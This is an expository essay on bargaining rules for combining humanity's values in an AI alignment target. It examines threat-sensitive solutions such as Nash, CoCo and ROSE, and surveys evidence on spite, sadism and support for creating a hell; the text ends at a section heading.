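In the efficient arrangements, exactly one man plays each evening. If Luke plays on a fraction q of the evenings, his average utility is 4 + 3q and Matthew's is 10 − 7q. If failure to agree would mean silence, the Nash solution maximises (2 + 3q)(9 − 7q) and gives Luke about 31% of the evenings. If it would mean that both men play, the solution maximises (3 + 3q)(8 − 7q) and gives him about 7%.

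In Nash's 1953 model, too, Luke and Matthew would both threaten to play, though neither would want to carry out the threat. If the talks failed and Luke was playing, Matthew would get 3 by putting down his trumpet and 2 by continuing to play. Continuing would lower Matthew's payoff by one unit on his own scale and Luke's by six units on Luke's scale.

Braithwaite matched the two men's scales by a different method that was more favorable to Luke, giving him 17 evenings out of 43 and Matthew 26. Matthew still did better because he could stand the noise more easily.

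The philosopher John Rawls objected to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that giving people more because they have a threat advantage is not a conception of justice at all, though he found no mistake in the arithmetic. He pointed out that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, he would get to play whenever he liked under the same analysis. Rawls thought we must establish a morally acceptable starting point before we can learn anything about fairness from bargaining, and that the parties' existing preferences and powers do not provide one.

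A defender of threat-based solutions can answer that they were never meant to be just. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, follow Thomas Hobbes in asking which agreements people with unequal power will actually reach, and reserve moral judgement for the conditions they started from. They think standard theory gives power too little weight. In their example, two siblings are dividing an inheritance of ten euros. Going to court would cost seven euros, leaving two for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. Nash's 1950 solution splits equally the seven euros they save by settling, so they get 5.5 and 4.5.

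Esteban and Sákovics see no reason for the stronger sibling to accept an equal split of the savings. Once the siblings have agreed that the stronger gets at least two euros and the weaker at least one, they still have seven to divide, and they could go to court over those too. A second dispute would again give two euros to the stronger sibling and one to the weaker, so they concede those amounts as well. Repeating the argument divides all the money two to one, or about 6.67 euros to 3.33.

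This is plausible as a prediction about siblings with lawyers. But in a value bargain, nobody will go to court or to war if the imaginary talks break down. The designer is choosing a rule, so Rawls's objection applies to that choice, and the designer cannot excuse letting threats count by saying that the parties would have fought.

### The price of a weapon

Nash's threat model has a simple form when the parties can pay each other, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai called the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Each party gets half of the largest total the two could earn together, plus half of its advantage in an imaginary game where Ann tries to maximize her payoff minus Ben's and Ben tries to minimize it.

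Suppose Ann and Ben each sell hot dogs at either the beach or the airport. The beach has twice as many customers, and Ann sells twice as much as Ben would in the same spot. If they go to the same place, each loses half of their sales.

| | Ben's earnings | Ann's earnings | Ann's minus Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the beach | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Ben at the beach, Ann at the airport | 100 | 100 | 0 |
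| Ben at the airport, Ann at the beach | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Both at the airport | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Ann and Ben earn the most in total, $250, when she is at the beach and he is at the airport. In the imaginary game both go to the beach, because Ann has the larger advantage there whatever Ben does, and Ben does best to follow her. Her advantage is then $50. She gets half the total plus half her advantage, which is $125 + $25 = $150, and he gets the remaining $100. In reality, she has the beach to herself and pays him $50 to stay away.

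The pseudonymous writer Diffractor argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on bargaining theory, that this method gives worse results in richer settings than in a quarrel about hot dogs, where it seems sensible. Suppose Ben acquires an option that he doesn't care about and that Ann would pay $1,000 to avoid. In the imaginary game he uses it, which moves the difference between them by $1,000 in his favour, so he can demand an extra $500 in the real bargain. Ann now ends up with −$350 and Ben with $600, although he never actually uses the option and would have no reason to.

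The rule therefore gives everybody a motive to invent worse weapons, as Diffractor notes. Suppose the $1,000 weapon costs $400 to build. If Ann has none, Ben gets $500 from her by building one. If she has one, building his own saves him the $500 he would otherwise pay her. So he builds one either way, and by the same reasoning so does she. Their threats then cancel out, and each of them is $400 poorer.

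The CoCo value follows from a few reasonable-looking conditions, so anyone who rejects the result has to reject at least one of them. Diffractor blames the condition that a party should never lose by gaining an extra option. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If the first driver's car has no steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car is then fitted with a wheel, the opponent can demand that the first driver take turns swerving, so the extra option has made the first driver worse off.

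Ann might pay a good deal to someone who, by nature, could not avoid hurting her unless she paid. That does not mean she should pay Ben, who could choose not to use his weapon.

### Fallbacks that each side would keep to

Diffractor first proposes to allow only fallbacks that the parties would carry out if talks failed. The disagreement point would have to be an equilibrium, in which each party's act is the best one for its own purposes, given what the others are doing. If Ann and Ben split the surplus over such a point equally, neither can pick an act merely because the other would make concessions to avoid it.

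This rule deals with Ben's weapon if firing it would cost him even a cent. If firing it would cost him nothing, he is indifferent, so firing is still one of his best options. The rule would then need a further clause about what an indifferent party does.

One of the two larger problems Diffractor admits is that a game can have many equilibria, and the proposal does not choose among them. Luke and Matthew, for example, each do best to keep quiet if the other is going to play, so "Matthew plays every evening" and "Luke plays every evening" are both equilibria. Both are efficient, so there is no surplus left to split, and the men disagree only about which one to use. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can follow a shared signal such as a coin toss. That would let the musicians alternate, but it would also let them follow a coin weighted to any degree in either man's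 favour.

The other problem appears with three or more parties. What a group could demand depends on what it would get without everyone else, which depends on whether the others would unite against it, split into teams or act alone. A bargain among all humanity would have an astronomical number of possible groups, and there is no agreed account of how the rest would respond to any of them.

One reader of Diffractor's post suggested using what actually happens when talks break down, because parties might otherwise find that they would do better by refusing the scheme. The reader acknowledged that people who reach agreement never observe the conflict they avoided, and suggested looking at cases where bargaining had failed, but a value bargain has no such cases.

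### Is a threat policy a legitimate choice?

This repair depends entirely on the claim that an extreme threat is not credible because the threatener would not want to carry it out if the other side refused to give in. Another commenter on the same post rejects this claim because it evaluates the threat after the talks have failed, which some decision theorists think is the wrong time.

Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses in advance the policy that will do best across all the situations it might face, and keeps to that policy even in a situation where breaking it would be better for the agent. Functional decision theory gives similar advice in cases like this one. An agent who reasons this way can adopt the policy "if bargaining breaks down, I drive straight on". The commenter argues that she should, because her opponents then give way, so she gets more and the crash never happens.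 On this view, the CoCo value describes what reasonable agents would choose, and its imaginary fight is not absurd.

But the argument works equally well for the victim. If Ben's policy is never to give in to threats, Ann has no reason to threaten him. An updateless agent can adopt either policy, but each is best only if the other party gives in. Two updateless drivers playing chicken will crash if both commit to going straight. The outcome depends on who commits first, or who counts as having committed first, and neither theory gives a symmetrical answer. The CoCo value provides one by assuming that everyone makes the worst threats available and gives in to the threats they face.

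So the commenter is probably right that making a threat can be rational, but that does not settle which rule a designer should use. The parties to a value bargain cannot walk out, and the designer decides whose commitments the model will recognise. Recognising Ann's commitment to hurt Ben while ignoring Ben's commitment not to pay is a choice by the designer, and so is the reverse.

### Paying for what the other side wants to do

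Diffractor later devised a different rule, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. In the simplest case, Ben makes all the choices and Ann can only pay him. Suppose he has two options. His favourite is worth 41 to him and nothing to her, and the other is worth 30 to him and 50 to her. Under the ROSE value, Ann pays him 11 to take the second option, plus a cent so that he prefers it. He ends up with 41, the same as if he had ignored her, and she keeps 39.

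If Ben could do 1,000 of damage to Ann without losing anything himself, his payoff would rise from 60.5 to 560.5 under the CoCo value. Under the ROSE value he would still get 41, since harming Ann gives him nothing he wants.

Five conditions are enough to force this answer when only Ben can act:

- The outcome is efficient.
- Neither party gets less than it could secure alone.
- A duplicate of an existing option changes nothing.
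- Ben never loses by having more options.
- Giving Ben buttons that merely destroy value changes nothing.

The proof starts from a different situation, in which Ben can choose between the option that gives him 30 and Ann 50 and a button that gives him 41 and Ann 39. Ben can secure 41, Ann cannot get less than 39, and they can have at most 80 together, so he gets 41 and she gets 39. Ben then gains the power to destroy value, which changes nothing by the last condition. Next he gains his favourite option, worth 41 to him and nothing to Ann. He could already produce that result by pressing the button and destroying Ann's 39, so the option counts as a duplicate and the outcome stays the same. Finally, Ben loses the button and the power to destroy value. He cannot gain from losing options, and he can still secure 41 with his favourite, so he stays at 41 and, by efficiency, Ann gets 39. Ben now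 has only the two options from the original problem, so the answer holds there.

When both parties can act, the rule calculates their values as if chance decided who moves first. The first mover assumes the other will pursue his own interest, and pays him as little as possible to cooperate. Each party's value is the average of what it gets in the two orders. The result has the same form as the CoCo value, but it measures each party's advantage by how much surplus it could extract by moving first, instead of by how far it could push the other down. A weapon that would hurt Ben equally whatever he did lowers what he could earn alone and what the two could earn together by the same amount, so neither the difference between those amounts nor the payment changes.

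Diffractor does not claim that this makes the bargain proof against threats. The destroy buttons in the fifth condition work unconditionally, but a cleverer threat is conditional. Ann arranges things so that every response by Ben goes badly for him except the one she prefers. That can still earn her something, but the amount depends on what she stands to gain, whereas under the CoCo value it depends on how badly she can hurt him. A scheme that would make her $10 richer and him $100 poorer is worth about $10 to her, because he can pay her that much to drop it and keep the rest of the surplus.

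If both sides perfect their conditional threats, the result approaches a coin toss over which side gets everything it wants. That is tolerable in a dispute over hot dogs, but in a bargain over AI values that includes a sadist, it is close to the random draw of ballots that let Cederborg's fanatics win.

Without money, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the parties would have to bargain over which to use. The five-condition proof covers only the case where one party acts, and the general version has weaker support.

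Extending the rule to many parties also produced a failure, which Diffractor illustrated with a bomb in a shared house. The bomb counts as a party and prefers going off to not going off by one dollar. The first version of the rule averaged over all the teams the parties could form. Nearly every team was worse off with the bomb as a member, so the rule assigned the bomb a payoff close to −1, although it could get 0 by exploding. It therefore exploded, doing enormous harm to people who could have paid it a dollar not to. The final version guarantees every party at least what it could secure alone, so the bomb gets its dollar.

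A party that wants destruction, like a bomb that wants to go off, is not making a threat. Any bargaining rule that guarantees each party at least its own best alternative to a deal must make concessions to such a party, and the more it wants the destruction, the larger those concessions must be.

### Can the designer simply forbid threats?

Banning threats may look simpler than all of this. Bostrom wanted to ban blackmail in his parliament, but he had not worked out how.

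A ban on threats is needed because the parliament's ordinary procedures let delegates make them. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, let delegates trade votes, propose new options and make deals before they vote. They count it as a strength that everyone has a reason to offer concessions, so that the final lottery contains no ballots that others would strongly want to avoid. A delegate who wants only land can therefore propose a hell as a new option, threaten to vote for it, and wait for others to offer concessions.

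The designer of a value bargain can enforce a ban on threats more easily than a court, because his model gives him full knowledge of what the parties want. He can work out how each delegate would vote if nobody could offer it anything, and use those votes to set the disagreement point. A delegate who wants land then has to vote for land. This applies the earlier test with Ann's lever to votes, and it would remove the most obvious threats.

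Requiring honest votes leaves some harder cases. In the discussion of *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one commenter describes Yudkowsky's worry that a delegate could threaten to vote no on something important to others, who would then be desperate to trade for his vote. If the delegate mildly prefers no, he can honestly vote that way and still demand large concessions to switch. If he doesn't care, any vote is honest, so the rule has to specify how indifferent delegates vote.

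Holding out for a better deal is also a kind of threat. A seller who refuses a price, even though she would rather accept it than go home with nothing, is committing herself to an act she doesn't want. A ban on threats that covered her would abolish bargaining. David Gauthier's proviso, which bars people from gaining by making others worse off, is one attempt to distinguish her from a blackmailer.

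Another reader in the same discussion thought threats were one symptom of putting intelligent agents into the procedure, since they would find creative ways to misbehave. The reader suggested using a fixed algorithm to determine which deals each delegate accepts. This would prevent surprises, but someone would have to specify in the algorithm how much a person may demand for giving up a wish to harm others, which is the question the bargaining was supposed to settle.

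### What a ban leaves in place

Even if the ban worked perfectly and nobody could vote for an outcome they didn't want, it would make no difference to Cederborg's fanatics or to the spiteful Ben. Their fallback votes already reflect what they want, so the disagreement point would be just as bad.

Yudkowsky's example shows how much of the problem remains. It applies the Nash rule to a hundred separate parties and assumes a hell K times as bad as a good future is good. One of the hundred is a man who wants only resources for himself. He can vote for his own enrichment, vote for hell as a threat, or be someone who sincerely values ruling over a hell as much as he now values owning everything.

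| The man's position | Share of the future if K = 100 | Share if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants resources and votes for them | 1% | 1% |
| Wants resources and threatens hell | 1.01% | 10% |
| Sincerely values hell | 2% | 11% |

The threat gains the threatener almost nothing at K = 100, because he has to give up his own 1% chance of owning everything to make it. At K = 1,000 it multiplies his share by ten. An effective ban on threats returns his share to 1% but leaves the sincere man's at 11%.

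With the ban in place, the man would therefore benefit from becoming sincere, even if he does not yet want anyone to suffer. His wish for resources is reason enough, because becoming someone who would love to run a hell would get him ten more percentage points of the future. He can also expect that the hell will never exist, since the others will give in.

The ROSE value doesn't remove this incentive. In the example where Ben could do 1,000 of damage to Ann, the weapon was worth nothing to him because he had no interest in hurting her. Suppose he comes to enjoy it, so that taking his favourite option and hurting her is worth a total of 200 to him. He can now claim 200 instead of 41. Ann pays him 170 to take the option worth 30 to him and 50 to her, which leaves her with −120. This is consistent with the five conditions, which protect her only from threats that Ben does not want to carry out.

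A commenter on Diffractor's post raises a related objection to requiring fallbacks to be equilibria. If threats don't count but preferences do, parties have an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining starts, so that they would honestly choose to do what they would otherwise have threatened. The commenter did not think this a very strong objection because, as far as they knew, the scheme already gave no incentive for honest reporting.

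That concession matters less in a bargain over values. If the machine modeling the parties can identify their preferences accurately, nobody can gain by lying about them, and the only way left to cheat is to actually change them.

One person among eight billion would gain very little by becoming hateful unless the skew is enormous, and people usually cannot take up a hatred just because it would be useful. Both obstacles are smaller for an organised movement, which represents many voters and can teach hostility to its members and their children over decades. The movement would also need to know well in advance that a bargain was coming and how the rule worked. This is not evidence that anyone would try, but it is a reason not to publish such a rule long before using it. Withholding the rule is awkward for a procedure that is supposed to win everyone's consent.

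The parliament's own rules could even let delegates change their preferences. In the *Polymath-style attack* discussion, one participant proposed that delegates trade temporary changes to their preferences instead of votes, to imitate persuasion. A delegate who could alter its preferences freely would be able to adopt a hatred during the negotiation, vote on it sincerely and then drop it. A designer can prevent this by fixing every delegate's preferences before the talks begin.

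Fixing people's preferences on the day the talks begin does not help with changes that people made earlier. Discounting any hatred that a person acquired for the sake of bargaining would still miss hatred that was passed on to others. Suppose a movement's founder cultivated a hatred for leverage and raised his grandchildren in it. They have never heard of the plan, would pull Ann's lever in secret and for no pay, and would go on hating if there were no bargain, so they would pass any test of whether they are bluffing.

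## Would hostile preferences survive better information and reflection?

The founder's grandchildren hate sincerely, so a test for bluffing will not detect their hostility. But CEV starts from idealised preferences, and the grandchildren might want something else if they knew more and had thought for longer. If idealisation removed every hostile preference, those of fanatics, spiteful people and sadists would not enter the bargaining. Whether we can reasonably hope for this depends on how much hostility people have now and what sustains it.

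### Paying to make a stranger poorer

Economists look for spite with games in which people can pay to destroy someone else's money. *Antisocial Preferences*, an essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, describes the basic "joy of destruction" game. Two players get $10 each, and each may pay $1 to burn $5 of the other's money. Neither has done anything to the other, and burning brings no gain. If a player minds a stranger's gains s times as much as he values his own, as Ben did with Ann, he burns only when s is above 0.2. At s = 0.2, Ben would get 58% of the unit under the Nash solution instead of half.

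Edge also reports a study by Sebastian Prediger and colleagues of livestock herders in southern Namibia. Of the herders on poor rangeland, 40% burned their partner's money, compared with about 23% of those on better land.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) gives a similar figure for a different task. It estimates from people's choices how much weight they put on their own payoff and on another person's. A third of the choosers gave the other person's payoff a negative weight, a share the paper describes as well above what earlier studies report. Outside this minority, the typical chooser gave a stranger's payoff roughly a ninth of the weight he gave his own. About 11% of choosers put a negative weight on their own payoff. Some may have wanted to lose, but careless choosing would produce the same pattern and would also inflate the count of spiteful people.

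We can't tell why someone burns another person's money just from seeing them do it. In the experiment described in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), each participant got 40 tokens worth £0.40 and could spend them to cut the bonuses of people who had earned up to £1 by solving tasks. Participants knew that burning money made nobody richer. But the researchers designed the experiment so that the main motive for burning would be that the target had used an AI model to look up the answers and so didn't deserve the bonus. Participants who burned money might have seen themselves as defending honest work.

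Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, observed punishment that is harder to defend. They ran a game with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. Each player decides how much to pay into a common fund that benefits all the players, and can then spend money to reduce other players' earnings. In Boston, Nottingham, Zurich, Chengdu and a few other cities, people mostly punished freeloaders. Elsewhere, some groups punished the most generous contributors as much as the least generous, and in some of them this cancelled the benefit punishment otherwise has for cooperation.

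Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* adds that the results correlate highly with national income, although either could cause the other. Differences this large between places suggest that circumstances matter a good deal, which is mildly encouraging if we hope that better circumstances would remove the behaviour.

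### Cruelty in the laboratory

A person can burn a stranger's money without wanting anyone to suffer. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether ordinary people enjoy cruelty by offering 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. Those who chose to kill received three live pill bugs, named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.

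About 27% chose to kill the bugs and another 27% chose to help. Some of these students might just have disliked toilets more, so the percentages don't show how many were sadists. But students who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying hurting people were more likely to choose killing, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation increase in score. Among the high scorers, those who killed bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did another job.

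The second experiment is more relevant to bargaining because it tested whether people would work for the chance to hurt someone. Another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent who, unknown to them, did not exist. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, but the opponent never did. When blasting took no extra work, students with high scores for sadism, psychopathy or narcissism used it more. Some students first had to count how often a letter appeared in paragraphs of nonsense. Buckels and colleagues report that only sadists would do this tedious work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

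Questionnaire results are similar. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, people who scored higher on affective sadism said they were more willing to inflict the kind of harm they had just read about, with a correlation of 0.41 for harm in general. Scales like these rank people from less to more sadistic, so they do not measure what share of a population would want a living victim in an otherwise perfect future.

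### Who wants a hell?

The hell survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is much closer to Cederborg's case. The researchers questioned 3,082 people and kept the 1,084 who met their standards for careful answering. Besides the statement about building a hell, they tested two others in favour of eternal torment, with the same checks on how long the torment should last and how many people deserve it.

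| Statement (paraphrased) | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it for evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

When asked what proportion of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, more than half of respondents said 1% or more, and a quarter said at least 7%. Wanting to create hell had a correlation of 0.25 with a measure of sadism and 0.26 to 0.37 with several questions about fanaticism. These correlations are modest, so most of the variation in people's answers must come from something else.

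People can believe in hell without wanting it to exist. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* reports a survey in which nearly 57% of Americans said hell is a literal place of eternal punishment for some people, but only 23% accepted that the smallest sin deserves damnation. If the two samples are at all comparable, most Americans who believe in hell would not insist on creating one.

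The paper on the six-country survey cautions that the questions were abstract, that their meaning may have differed between translations, and that paid online respondents may have rushed. Many respondents also contradicted themselves from one question to the next, so the table counts only those who answered consistently.

### From small sums to the far future

A value bargain requires a ranking of whole futures, most of which nobody has thought about, and a game played for a few dollars is very little evidence of how people would rank them. A player who destroys $5 of a stranger's money out of mischief may be horrified by torture, and one who would never do so may still want heretics burned at the stake.

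The studies also count how many people act cruelly, whereas influence in a bargain depends heavily on how much each person cares. Nobody in these experiments had to say how much of a good future they would give up so that others could suffer. The students who counted letters did put up with a few minutes of boredom to be cruel, but researchers cannot ethically test whether people would make larger sacrifices to hurt a real victim.

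The evidence could overstate or understate how common hostile preferences are. Some people who approve of hell in a survey would not impose it if they had the power, while others will have kept quiet about wishes they know are shameful. Still, the evidence makes it hard to maintain that only a few unusually cruel people are hostile. All of it, however, describes people before idealisation, and the effect of idealisation depends on why they are hostile.

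### If a god demands it

Suppose a fanatic wants heretics to suffer because he believes God has ordered it. If he is mistaken about God, a better-informed version of him would know that nobody gave the order and would lose his reason to obey. Better information could change his mind even if God exists, because Christianity and Islam both teach that God alone made hell and that judgement belongs to him. Most believers would therefore regard a hell built by human beings as blasphemy. According to the survey, no serious theologian is known to have proposed one.

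Idealisation should therefore help a lot, but perhaps less than it first seems. The survey's first statement asks people to suppose that hell does not exist, so those who agreed still wanted hell to exist after setting aside their belief in it. They had not set aside the rest of their religion, but religion may not fully explain their answers, since most people in China are atheist or agnostic and China is in the group with the higher rates.

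The belief may also be a cover, like Fred's claim that Steve had to be stopped. The survey includes the conjecture that some people would misread scripture to rationalise sadism. If such a person loses his faith, he still has the wish that made the doctrine attractive and can look for another justification.

### If the victims deserve it

Suppose that Fred has no ulterior motive and simply thinks wrongdoers ought to suffer. Better information could show him that Steve is innocent or did less harm than everyone thought. Calm reflection could also change his sense of proportion. Studies of punishment suggest that most people want wrongdoers to suffer partly for its own sake, but they usually have in mind a small number of serious offenders and a limited punishment. It is hard to see how anyone could deserve unending pain for what they did in one lifetime. People who accept hell but wouldn't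 send anyone there for a small sin are already thinking about proportion.

Better information can also increase the number of people Fred considers guilty, because a fully informed Fred would know about every secret cruelty of everyone alive. Cederborg's Jeff, the animal-rights activist, became vindictive through this kind of knowledge.

Moral reasoning does not reliably make people less hostile either. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) analyses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. In the paper's model, a player rejects some positive offers if and only if he is at least slightly spiteful. The model also includes "universalization", or asking what would happen if everyone acted as one does oneself, which amplifies whatever feelings a person has towards others. A slightly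 spiteful player therefore rejects more offers the more he universalizes. This result comes from a model of a simple game, but it conflicts with the assumption that anyone who thinks harder about morality will become more forgiving.

### If they enjoy it

A sadist already knows that his victim is in pain, and he likes it, so learning more about the victim may not change his preference. He could still learn something about himself. Arbital gives the example of a person who believes he campaigns against green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would notice how bitter he felt towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind because he disapproves of bitterness.

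*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a forum post about values that might spoil humanity's future, points out that some people with sadistic or psychopathic traits would get rid of their urges if they could, but others approve of them and regard empathy as weakness. The post leaves open how many people are in the first group. Yudkowsky's extrapolation includes making each person more like the person they wish they were. This would remove the urges of a sadist who doesn't want them, but it would make one who approves of them more fully the sadist he wants to be.

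Laboratory findings suggest other ways a sadist's preferences might change. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review, notes that people behave less aggressively towards someone they are told shares their first name, birthday or fingerprint. In one experiment, people who saw themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. Buckels and colleagues noticed that their more sadistic students seemed to feel somewhat less pleasure overall, although the difference was not statistically significant, and they speculated that cruelty makes up for a low level of ordinary enjoyment. If so, sadists who enjoyed ordinary life more might lose interest in cruelty.

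These are reasons for hope, but none of them involves someone correcting an error. A shared birthday, for example, doesn't give anyone a reason not to hurt others. A designer who decides that idealised people feel close to everyone else and are in a good mood has chosen to make them kinder, not better informed.

### If they are competing

Some hostility looks like a response to scarcity. The herders on poor land burned more money, and Edge cites Edward Miguel's finding that murders of "witches" in rural Tanzania double when crops fail. The victims are typically elderly women killed by relatives, who blame them for the failure and then have one fewer person to feed. With better information, people would stop believing in witchcraft, and in a rich enough future they would not go hungry.

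Neither plenty of food nor better information would settle who ranks above whom, though. Edge also describes work by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues on "last place aversion", in which people near the bottom of the income distribution oppose redistribution because those below might catch up with them. David Althaus, who co-wrote the post on fanaticism, thinks zero-sum contests for status could become more common as scarcity recedes.

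This sort of rival may be easier to satisfy than the others. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a co-author argues that "pure conquerors", who want power without hating anyone, would in principle be open to reflection and compromise. A man like Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world, might settle for being the champion of one contest among thousands, but not if he wants everyone to obey him.

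### Would a safe and well-informed tyrant choose well?

Optimists about idealisation expect better information and reflection to remove most of this hostility. Arbital's example is a person who wants revenge on the Capulets, the family that feuds with Romeo's in Shakespeare's play, but who would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The same hope could extend to brutal rulers. A tyrant kills his rivals because he is afraid of them, and he believes many false things because nobody dares to correct him. If he were perfectly safe, unimaginably rich and well informed, he could let everyone else live well while giving up almost nothing, so perhaps he would.

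In an interview quoted in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says that one should not expect a head of state with really bad values to turn nice after becoming wealthy or powerful. He adds that some people intend nasty things and would still intend them if they knew more. The post also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wonders whether all humans would arrive at the same values on reflection and gives Stalin as a doubtful case.

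The Capulet example is weaker than it looks. The long talk succeeds because revenge causes harms such as feuds and broken institutions, and the person cares more about avoiding these than about punishing the Capulets. A superintelligent AI could punish the Capulets without starting a feud, so the argument about civilisation would no longer apply. The avenger would then have to decide whether he wants them to suffer for its own sake, which the talk did not address.

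No tyrant has been as safe as an AI could make him, so history offers no clean test of the claim about tyrants. Even Stalin and Mao, who kept power until they died, could fear a coup. There is some indirect evidence, however. The post on fanaticism argues that torture in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prisons often went beyond what deterrence, control or the search for information required, which suggests that the torturers also wanted to punish. Safety would remove a tyrant's practical reasons for cruelty, but not the desire to punish.

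The sceptics' case also has a gap. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that fanatical ideologies forbid doubt and criticism, so they would probably resist idealisation. That is a good reason to expect trouble in a real period of public deliberation, where fanatics can refuse to listen. It matters much less in a hypothetical one, because the AI works out what fanatics would think if they had heard all the arguments, and their refusal to reflect does not show what that would be.

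Better information and reflection might change a Nazi's preferences a great deal. Nazi racial theory made false claims about biology and history, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* allows that a "Bayesian Nazi", who held his beliefs with less than total certainty, would be open to changing his mind. The paper also says that many fanatics are capable of reform, and that many followers are ordinary people looking for meaning or going along with a group. But it says that some fanatics may endorse their values even after idealisation.

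Hostile preferences might survive better information and reflection, because wanting heretics to suffer is not inconsistent. Arbital's version of extrapolation also gives a person somewhat more self-control, and the article acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others. A fanatic who sometimes pities a heretic may see the pity as a temptation, which he would suppress if he had more self-control. To get a kinder result, the designer would have to favor the pity over the man's own idea of his better self.

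Idealisation would probably remove much of the hostility that depends on false beliefs, fear or hunger, but it would have less effect on judgements about what people deserve or on cruelty that people are proud of. Nobody knows how many people have hostile preferences of these last two kinds. Researchers could learn something by discussing the question at length with the survey respondents who wanted a hell, then asking them again, although a long conversation is a poor substitute for knowing everything.

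### A small remainder may be enough

Suppose that 11% of people want a hell today, the bottom of the survey's range, and that reflection changes the minds of 99 in 100 of them. The remaining 0.11% would be about 9 million people. By the break-even formula for the random draw, everyone else would rather give up the whole future than face the draw if the worst outcome is more than about 900 times as bad as the best is good. If reflection failed to change the minds of only one in 10,000, about 88,000 people would remain, and the threshold would rise to about 91,000 times. Whether these thresholds are reassuring depends on how bad a superintelligence could make a person's life.

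Other bargaining rules give the remaining 0.11% less. Under the Nash solution, with everyone bargaining separately and the worst outcome 1,000 times as bad as the best is good, they would get about 0.23% of the future. For them to get everything, the worst outcome would have to be more than 800,000 times as bad. But a spiteful person who minds every unit that goes to anyone else can get a large share without the power to hurt anyone. One such person among a hundred took half the resource.

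Reflection is most likely to change the minds of people whose hostility was mild or confused, and they would have demanded the least in the negotiation. Their change of mind would help the others less than if the same number of hostile people, chosen at random, changed their minds. Jeff would still be hostile, since he became hostile by learning the facts.

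## Can the disagreement point be set so that hostility earns nothing?

The few people who stay hostile after reflection benefit from the disagreement point in PCEV, the pretence that one ballot will be drawn at random. In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky dropped the random draw but did not name a replacement. A good replacement would give a hostile party no more than they would have got if they had wished nobody harm.

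### Letting the majority decide

Without the draw, a man who wants a hell and has 1% of the votes loses, so the others don't have to offer him anything. Cederborg considers this fix in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, starting with the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, which requires a voting rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote.

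Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice, all else equal, if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their favourite outcome, which includes this harm, wins every one-on-one vote by 51 to 49, so any rule that meets the criterion selects it. Scott Garrabrant's version of the criterion, in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes, gives the same result, because the majority prefers the lottery that is certain to produce its favourite.

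Nobody in this majority has to feel strongly. In ordinary politics, people who barely care about persecuting half the population will not risk a civil war over it, and the officials they elect face legal limits and rivals. A powerful AI could carry out the persecution without the people who voted for it risking or giving up anything.

The random draw would stop this majority. Suppose a member of the majority values her ideal future at 1, the same future without the persecution at 0.99, and the minority's favourite future at 0.5. Without a deal, her expected value is 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.5, or about 0.76, so she would gladly drop the persecution in return for the minority's votes. But restoring the draw would also restore the advantage of Cederborg's fanatics, so he concludes that the repair replaces one serious problem with another.

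In the six-country survey about creating a hell, no group of countries had more than 25% in favour, so a hostile majority may seem unlikely. But Cederborg warns that idealisation could produce larger blocs than we see today if many people value agreeing with the majority for its own sake.

A hostile group may not need half the votes either. If two large blocs have 45% and 44% and a hostile one has 11%, any two of them make a majority, so the hostile bloc can offer its votes to one large bloc in return for permission to punish the other. Its partner gives up very little, since the harm falls on the excluded bloc. The two large blocs could prevent this by uniting, but majority rule doesn't require them to.

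A designer could also try to measure how much people care without a disagreement point. One method rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance across the available options, then picks the option with the highest total. Cederborg's counterexample is a man who wants one exact outcome and considers all others equally worthless. With n options, his utilities have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so after rescaling his favourite is worth about √n more than any other option. If an ordinary person's utilities are spread evenly between her worst and best options, those two end up only about 3.5 apart after rescaling. With 10²¹ options, the man outvotes about 9 billion such people, and a successor AI has far more possible designs than that. A fanatic who insisted on one exact punishment would have the same power.

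### Leaving nobody worse off

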